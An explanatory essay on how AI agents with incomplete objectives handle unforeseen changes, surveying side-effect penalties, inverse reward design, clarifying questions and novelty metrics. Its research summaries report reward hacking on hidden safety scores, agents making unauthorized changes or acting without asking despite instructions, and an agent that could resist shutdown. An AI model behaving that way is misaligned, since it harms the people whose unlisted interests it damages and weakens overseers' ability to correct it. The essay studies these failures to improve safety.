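Noticing the floor doesn't solve the problem either. A robot that detects the new surface and even predicts the scratches still gets its highest score by crossing. It also has no reason to investigate the surface, because scratches don't lower its score.

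Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a general version of this for agents that make a single decision. They draw the decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If nothing in the diagram links an observation to the agent's utility, given the agent's decision and its other observations, then the observation has no value to the agent and at least one optimal policy ignores it.

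In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades. An applicant's high school affects the grade and gender does not, so the predictor has a reason to use the high school but not gender. This suits the university, but the building manager has a problem because the robot has no reason to respond to the floor.

A designer who follows the stated score might not even install a sensor that can recognize the surface. Suppose one building in ten has such a floor, and all the buildings have the same two routes. On the intended objective, a robot that can't recognize the surface does best by always taking the detour, which scores 86, while a robot that can recognize it averages 89.6. The sensor therefore adds 3.6 points per trip on the intended objective and nothing on the stated one.

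### When adapting does the damage

A change can also be relevant to the stated objective but not to the intended one. This table measures relevance by the regret of keeping the old route.

| | Relevant to the intended objective | Irrelevant to the intended objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant to the stated objective** | A door on the route needs a different key (regret of 90 on both) | A new door opens a four-square route over a delicate carpet (stated regret 6, intended regret 0) |
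| **Irrelevant to the stated objective** | The manager lays a floor that the robot scratches (stated regret 0, intended regret 46) | Someone repaints the walls (regret of 0 on both) |

The route over the carpet scores 96 on the stated objective. If the damage again subtracts 50 points, the route is worth only 46 to the manager, who would prefer the robot to keep to its old route, worth 90. An agent that never notices the new door does what the manager wants, while one that adapts well gains 6 points on the stated objective and leaves the manager 44 points worse off.

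### Using up what the objective omits

On the carpet, the robot raises its score by giving up something the score leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent keeps making such trades.

In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each. The robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more resources, so a robot that keeps increasing one attribute must eventually reduce another. Each attribute also has a minimum.

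Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective. That would raise its score, so it had not finished optimizing.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with the values in the first row below.

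| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Stated score at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system increases overall value by using spare resources. It continues to do so when it begins taking resources from diversity and well-being, because the designers started with more of these than was ideal. After that, the stated score keeps rising while overall value falls below its starting level.

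Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the overall value eventually falls below any level you choose. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the minimum of zero stops the decline at 14.1. The second condition, compactness, roughly means that moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible to achieve or worse than the chosen level. This typically happens when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or uses more resources than the one before.

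In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is not the right condition. His example has two attributes, happiness and beauty, and an objective that includes only happiness. The resource limit is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20, and neither attribute can be negative. Compactness holds here, and optimizing happiness alone always ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. If both attributes start at 3, their sum falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet an incomplete objective can still do harm in such cases.

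Neth's simpler condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both hold, optimization that reaches its final state will leave people worse off than they are now. For the office building, this would mean that the manager prefers the present situation to a ruined floor, however quickly the boxes arrive. That seems plausible, but neither Neth's argument nor the original theorems show how long the decline would take.

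These results concern a world whose rules stay the same, so they don't directly cover novelty. But they suggest that an attribute left out of the objective is at more risk than it would be if the agent simply ignored it. A robot that ignored the floor might damage it if the shortest route happened to cross it, but one that keeps looking for a higher score has a reason to damage the floor whenever doing so saves time. A novelty such as the new door can give it another way to do this.

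The agent might also care to some extent about what its score omits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort between several kinds of quality. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which evaluation drives its behavior. If people give a kind of quality the weight w and the evaluators reward it with the weight r, the agent's own weight is

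λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not.

Suppose speed and care for the floor matter equally to the manager, with a weight of 1 each. The evaluation rewards only speed, also with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 for speed and 0.5 for care. If quality increases with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into speed and 20% into care, although an even split would be best. Wang and Huang prove that the agent always puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. The size of this shortfall depends on λ, which evaluators would have to estimate by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation.

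### The evaluator uses the same score

DARPA SAIL-ON's tests might miss this kind of failure, even though a firewall stopped teams from preparing an agent for a particular novelty, because every reaction score in the program's *Program Metrics* depends on task performance.

Suppose an evaluator tests two robots on the new floor, one that crosses it and one that takes the detour. The baseline robot scored 90 before the change and still crosses the floor afterwards. NRP, calculated here with the 2025 formula, compares the agent with the baseline's performance before the change, while PTI uses the baseline's performance after the change.

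| Score | Robot that crosses | Robot that takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| NRP, stated objective | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| PTI, stated objective | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| NRP, intended objective | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| PTI, intended objective | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The robot that protects the floor scores slightly worse at handling novelty on the stated objective, so an evaluator who chose between the robots on these scores would pick the one that scratches the floor. The crossing robot's PTI is 0.50 even on the intended objective, because the baseline robot scratches the floor too.

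Other measures have the same gap. Goel and colleagues define a novelty's impact as the agent's performance before the change minus its performance immediately afterwards. For the floor, that is 90 − 90 = 0. Pinto and colleagues would class the floor as neutral. They point out that every new item someone buys for a house is a sudden, lasting change for a household robot. Many of these items, such as a vase, matter to the owner for reasons unrelated to the robot's score.

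The evaluator may never include the new floor in a test. Dannenhauer and colleagues select novelties using a performance measure that the agent knows or can observe. The floor fails their controllability condition because no policy scores higher than crossing it. It also fails the relevance test in their experiment, because a planner that knew about the surface would still cross it. They call the changes that their conditions exclude "uninteresting" because such changes don't affect agents in the environment, but the new floor affects the manager even if it doesn't affect the robot.

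SAIL-ON's detection scores are an exception, because they don't depend on task performance. A robot gets credit for reporting the new floor if the test includes that floor. But it gets the same credit even if it then scratches the floor on every trip, because the credit is only for reporting a change.

Better information about the world wouldn't help the evaluator either. In the theory of Boult and colleagues, the oracle that calculates world regret would have information about every scratch, but it would still use the task's loss function. If that function has no term for scratches, world regret is zero. Every kind of regret in the theory can therefore be zero while the agent does something its owner would want to stop.

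A score with several parts can have the same problem. The score in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* covers only the target, friendly casualties and the time limit, so an agent could still get full marks if a novelty brought a civilian vehicle near the target and the attack destroyed both.

### Putting more into the score

Defenders of these tests can reply that the theory doesn't require a narrow objective. Boult and colleagues say that a task "could include a set of objectives", and a designer could give the robot a second objective, keeping the floor in good condition. With a penalty of 50 points for each crossing, the stated and intended objectives would agree, and the ordinary regret test would work.

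This is a good solution for the floor if the designer knows that floors can be damaged, gives the robot a way to recognize the damage, and sets a suitable penalty. With a penalty below 4 points, the robot would still cross. Adding more objectives still covers only what someone expected to matter.

A designer can reduce the need for foresight by rewarding a broader result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a social network's photo-tagging program might also be rewarded for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. An offensive tag would probably lower the reward on all three measures, even if nobody had listed offensive tags as a problem. Similarly, the delivery robot's score could include the building's total running costs, which would cover repairs to the floor, the carpet and much else.

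But the repair bill might arrive months later, and it would combine the robot's scratches with everyone else's. It would also leave out any damage the manager dislikes but never pays to repair. The designer still has to know enough about what the old score omitted to choose a result that reflects it.

Adding easily measured things to an objective can worsen results for things that are hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. If a school pays teachers according to test results, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. In the office building, a penalty for scratching the new floor might lead the robot to cross the carpet instead.

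Wang and Huang expect the gap to widen as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check (10 + 45), and 20 tools give at least 210 (20 + 190). An evaluator who adds three checks per tool covers at most 55% of them with 10 tools and 29% with 20. However, this calculation counts every kind of quality equally, and the unchecked ones may not matter much. Designers could also use methods that don't need a complete list, such as side-effect penalties and inverse reward design.

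### Leaving the rest to people

A different defense is that the robot should stay narrow. Its job is to deliver boxes, and the manager is responsible for the building. A simple score is easier to understand and test than one meant to include everything the manager values. A robot that acts on its own estimate of what matters might also reject a reasonable route or waste time protecting things nobody cares about.

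This is a sensible way to use many tools, but it gives the people around them a lot to do. Someone has to notice that the robot should not cross the new floor, have the power to stop or redirect it, and act before the damage is done. If the robot makes 20 trips each working day and the manager inspects the floor only on Fridays, the robot can cross 100 times before an inspection. At 46 points a crossing, the regret on the intended objective comes to 4,600 points, while the robot gains only 400 points on its own score compared with taking the detour.

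Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this kind of supervision as a person who, at regular intervals, looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. They prove that this can keep improving things for people if the objective always includes the attributes where a given amount of resources currently makes the most difference to them, the robot doesn't waste resources, and it doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react. If the robot might waste resources, the best result the person can guarantee is no change, by switching it off immediately.

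Neth objects that this requires people to measure everything they care about, and that they used a simplified objective because they couldn't do that. He considers a less demanding version in which people only need to tell whether things are getting better or worse, and stop the robot if they are getting worse. Even that can be difficult, because harm may appear long after its cause and other things may be changing at the same time. For example, the manager might see scratches and blame the office chairs.

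Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on an economic model that separates the right to make a decision from the practical ability to make it, which depends on having the necessary information. The manager has the right to reroute the robot, but needs to know that it is scratching the floor. The robot may be the only one there when the scratches appear, and it won't have recorded them if its designers told it to disregard floor surfaces. The defense is a good reason for the robot not to choose a new route on its own, but not for it to leave the new floor out of its log.

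## Judging relevance beyond the stated objective

A designer who can't list everything that matters can still give an agent some reason to protect what the list leaves out. The agent can treat its stated reward as incomplete evidence of what people want, receive a penalty for side effects, or ask someone. Only the first approach was originally developed for agents that encounter something unfamiliar, so it isn't obvious how well the other two handle novelty.

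### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive into lava. But a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior in her tests, so her reward is no evidence that lava is harmless.

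Inverse reward design has two steps. In the first, the robot works out how likely each candidate for the intended reward is, given the stated one:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

A reward here is a list of weights, one for each feature of the world, such as the amount of grass the robot crosses.

- w is a candidate for the intended weights, and P(w) is its probability before the robot considers the stated reward.
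- w̃ is the stated weights, and M̃ is the training environment Alice had in mind when she wrote them.
- φ̃ is how much of each feature the robot meets on average when it follows the stated reward in training.
- β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards.
- Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, so a candidate gains nothing by scoring all behavior highly.

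Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that leads the robot around the grass in training and one that leads it across. Going around scores 2 points more than crossing under candidate A and 2 points less under candidate B. With β = 1, Alice would write the first reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, if she wanted A, and 12% if she wanted B. If the robot considered A and B equally likely beforehand, it considers A 88% likely after seeing the first reward.

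No training route crosses lava, so two candidates that differ only in how they score lava give Alice's choice the same probability. Her choice therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

In the second step, the robot plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of candidate rewards and have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst of them. Averaging over the candidates would waste the first step, because it leads to the same plan as a single reward with average weights. Finding the worst case requires a reference point, since a reward is only high or low compared with something. The best results came from comparing each route with typical behavior in training, which favors routes like those the robot already knows.

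The researchers tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. In the easier version, the robot had a lava indicator that had never come on in training, and it avoided lava much more reliably than a robot that took the reward literally. In the harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, none of which stood for lava. The method did about as well when they fitted the stated reward directly to these numbers. But every method did worse when a program first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labeled lava as the target.

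The approach suits novelty well because it works the same way no matter who or what put the lava there. But the robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that it would steer around a giant pot of gold.

It also assumes the stated reward is correct in the training environment, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. If the training building already had a delicate floor and the stated reward led the robot to scratch it, the robot would take this as evidence that scratches are acceptable.

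*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related kind of caution to language models. A reward model, which predicts how good a response is, can be badly wrong about responses unlike those it learned from. When choosing between several responses, the method therefore uses

cautious score = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty.

If λ is 1, a response with a predicted reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 5, so it ranks below one with a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 1, which scores 7. Unlike inverse reward design, this method doesn't require inferring what the designer wanted. But as with the pot of gold, an excellent option can be passed over because it is unusual.

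### Penalizing side effects

A designer can also penalize an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. The hard part is measuring change without a list of what matters. Krakovna and colleagues do this by measuring how many situations the agent can no longer bring about. They call the measure relative reachability:

d(s; b) = average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

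Here s is the current state and b is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus d times a chosen weight.

Suppose a grid world has 100 possible states, and a box stands between the agent and its goal. Pushing the box sideways puts 10 states permanently out of reach, so the penalty is 0.1. Pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck, puts 60 out of reach, so the penalty is 0.6.

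Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which replaces the states with a set of extra rewards that the agent doesn't pursue. The penalty for an action is how much it changes the agent's ability to earn these rewards, compared with doing nothing. Increases count as well as decreases, because otherwise an agent could resist being switched off without any penalty. The extra rewards can even be random, and five were enough in the researchers' grid worlds. The researchers explain that random rewards work because many goals depend on the same things. A broken vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase.

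Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) propose the third measure in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their agent earns extra reward for remaining able to do tasks that someone might give it later. One version compares the agent with a baseline agent that has done nothing so far, and gives full credit for any future task the agent could do at least as well as the baseline.

They tested this on several small grids. In one, a vase stands on the shortest route. In another, the agent has to move a box and can push it either into a corner or somewhere it can still be moved. In the third, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner, and the agent should not interfere. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per run.

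| Extra reward | Vase broken | Box stuck in corner | Sushi taken from diner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| For being able to return to the starting state | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second agent fails with the box because it can't restore the starting state whichever way it pushes, so it has no reason to choose the less harmful way.

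These figures come from exact calculations, which are practical only in very small worlds. In a harder puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An approximate version left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

Language models don't automatically avoid such effects. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version of the box puzzle. The models received one score, and a second, hidden score also covered safety. Every model's hidden score was 6 to 10 points lower than the score it received, out of a maximum of about 45. The prompts described neither the goal nor what counted as safe, so the models had to work out that a stuck box might matter.

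*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the extra rewards with other models' ratings. In a text adventure game, this cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% while the agent earned a similar reward.

### Changes the agent did not cause

The sushi grid shows why the baseline is needed. Once the diner eats the sushi, nobody can do any future task that involves it, so without a baseline the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. A baseline removes that reason, because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) include the baseline to filter out outcomes the agent did not cause.

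A novelty usually occurs whether or not the agent acts. When the building manager lays the new floor that the delivery robot's wheels can scratch, the floor is in the baseline too, so its arrival adds nothing to the penalty. Likewise, the robot incurs no penalty for passing a leaking pipe without reporting it, because the pipe would be leaking even if the robot had done nothing. Under attainable utility preservation, the robot could even be penalized for reporting the leak if the repair changed what the robot could do later.

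Scratches don't cancel out, because the floor would have none if the robot had stayed still. Any of the three measures could lead the robot to take the detour, as long as its model of the world includes scratches. These measures can therefore improve how an agent responds to a change, but they give it no reason to notice or report the change.

Using the starting state as the baseline would count outside changes against the agent, giving it a reason to prevent or undo them. In the 2018 experiments, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the diner's sushi. A delivery robot might likewise try to stop the manager from laying the floor.

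The two papers by Krakovna and colleagues also differ on when the imagined inaction should begin. In 2018 they preferred to restart it at every step, because if it begins at the start of the task, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. In 2020 they recommended beginning at the start of the task, because with a restart at every step, an agent that has opened a door has no reason to close it before the wind knocks over a vase inside. In both versions, changes that the agent has no part in cancel out.

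A recent test of language-model agents has the same gap. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compares each change an agent makes with the changes the user authorized. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a series might cancel the whole series.

Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each completed about 88% of the tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The test is a useful measure of restraint, but an agent that reads about the user's cancelled hospital appointment and doesn't mention it would still get a perfect score, because it changed nothing.

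### Choosing what to ask

Someone who knows what the stated objective leaves out can tell the agent, but won't want to answer questions about every object in a building. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a way to choose which questions to ask.

Their robot sorts the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know about. Until someone gives permission, it leaves the unknown ones alone. In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and perhaps moving a box. The robot finds the features worth asking about as follows:

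1. It assumes that it may change every unknown feature and finds the best plan. The plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list.
2. It assumes that the carpet is off limits and plans again. The new plan moves a box and opens a door, so both go on the list.
3. It repeats this with different combinations of listed features off limits, until no new features appear.

Another box and another door in the building appear in none of these plans, so the robot never asks about them.

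The list may still be too long, so the robot chooses a few features to ask about in a single query. Suppose it can ask about only one, and it has a safe route worth 86 points, a route worth 88 that dirties a carpet, and a route worth 90 that moves a box. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the answer is no but it would have been allowed to move the box. It then scores 86 instead of 90, a loss of 4. If it asks about the box, the worst case is a loss of 2, so it asks about the box. Zhang and colleagues call this loss regret, and here it is used to compare questions rather than actions.

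The evaluation used 1,500 trials on grids with ten randomly placed carpets. Where comparison with an exhaustive search was possible, the method found equally good questions in less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when all ten carpets were worth asking about and the robot could ask about only four, which gave it 210 possible sets to choose from.

In the worst case, a robot with no safe route has to ask about every unknown feature. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, studies how to minimize the expected number of questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

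This method fits part of the problem well. The stated objective determines which questions are worth asking, and the person's answers cover what the objective leaves out. But the robot asks only about things it might change itself, so it would never ask about the leaking pipe.

The method also defines a violation as any difference from the starting state. If someone else moves a vase that the robot must not move, every later state counts as a violation, even though the robot did nothing. The robot could restart its planning from the state after the vase was moved, but the calculation would then no longer include the change.

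### Do language models ask?

Language-model agents can ask about anything they can put into words, but they often don't ask when they should. *Task Success Is Not Enough* included 45 ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fitted the description. The instructions told the agents to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of runs they made a change without asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models to ask either about every request or questions too vague to help. They propose training models on when and how to ask.

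In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent ask the user a question only if the expected gain exceeds the burden of answering it. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules. An agent might decide whether to investigate a change in much the same way.

How often a model asks questions does not reliably indicate how useful they are. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked the most and gained the most overall, but it gained the least per question on two of the three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of trials on one benchmark and had the highest gain per question of any model on any benchmark.

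These gains are all on the task the user set, which is a problem if the aim is to find what that task leaves out. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 software requests with missing information. Details of the error were most strongly associated with success, ahead of abstract descriptions of the goal. An agent that learns from such results will ask about error messages, but it has no reason to ask whether anyone else relies on the program it is about to change unless the tests check for that.

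### An unfamiliar object on the route

Suppose the delivery robot finds a tall object under a cloth on its usual route. If it pushes the object over, it can keep to its ten squares and score 90 points. If it takes the detour, it scores 86. The stated reward doesn't mention such objects, and the robot met none in training. The robot can't stand the object up again, and there is a 5% chance that the fall will break it, in which case the manager would lose 50 points.

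| Approach | What the robot does | Average value to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the reward literally | Pushes the object over | 87.5 |
| Inverse reward design with worst-case planning | Takes the detour | 86 |
| Side-effect penalty of more than 4 points | Takes the detour | 86 |
| Asking the manager | Pushes the object over only with permission | 89.8, minus the cost of the question |

The literal robot does better on average than the two cautious ones here, because the object will probably survive. The detour loses 4 points and breaking the object loses 50, so caution is better on average only if the chance of breakage is above 8%. If breakage lost 5,000 points, the threshold would fall to 0.08%. The case for caution therefore depends mainly on rare but very large losses.

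Neither cautious robot makes this calculation. The robot using inverse reward design judges pushing by its worst case, which is worth 40 points, so it would accept a detour of up to 59 squares to avoid a 5% risk. But it considers only a sample of possible rewards. If it draws 20, and each has a 5% chance of penalizing the push, there is a 36% chance that none of them does, in which case the robot will push the object over.

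The robot with the side-effect penalty doesn't consider what an object is worth. It treats knocking over an empty cardboard tube the same as knocking over an antique vase if it can't stand either one up again.

Asking is the best choice if the manager knows what is under the cloth and the question lowers the score by less than 2.3 points, which is what the answer would gain over simply pushing. One answer can also cover every later trip while the object stays there. Asking is the only one of these approaches that lets the manager know the object is there. But if the object stood beside the route, no plan would involve moving it, so the robot wouldn't ask, and none of the approaches would give it a reason to mention the object.

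### What the agent can represent

Each approach works only if the agent can represent the thing that nobody foresaw. Inverse reward design needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain only by its red, green and blue color values. A weighted sum of those values probably can't express "avoid lava", so no amount of inference would lead the robot to that reward.

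Side-effect measures compare states, so if the robot's model has a single state for both a scratched and an unscratched floor, scratching the floor doesn't change the state and the penalty is zero. Adding more random rewards to attainable utility preservation wouldn't help, because each would also give the two floors the same value.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has a complete model of the world and is unsure only about what the user will allow. The robot can't ask about a feature that isn't in its model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers such a case, in which a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it because the robot's model leaves out this effect. The article proposes that the robot learn from the user's feedback, or that someone alter the surroundings to prevent the damage. Both solutions require a person to notice the problem first.

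Language models have an advantage here because they already have words for most things a designer might forget. In Çağatan and Zhao's grids, the models correctly took the letter L to mean lava, though nobody had told them. Even so, when the lava was in a different place, GPT-5-mini averaged about −34 points, while a good agent could score about 40. In one run it recognized the lava but misjudged its own position and moved into it.

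An agent can also represent a new thing wrongly. Suppose the delivery robot's camera labels the covered object as an ordinary cardboard box, which the robot has often pushed aside in training, can push back into place, and has permission to move. The robot is then certain about the reward, detects no side effect to avoid, and has no reason to ask a question, so it pushes the object over.
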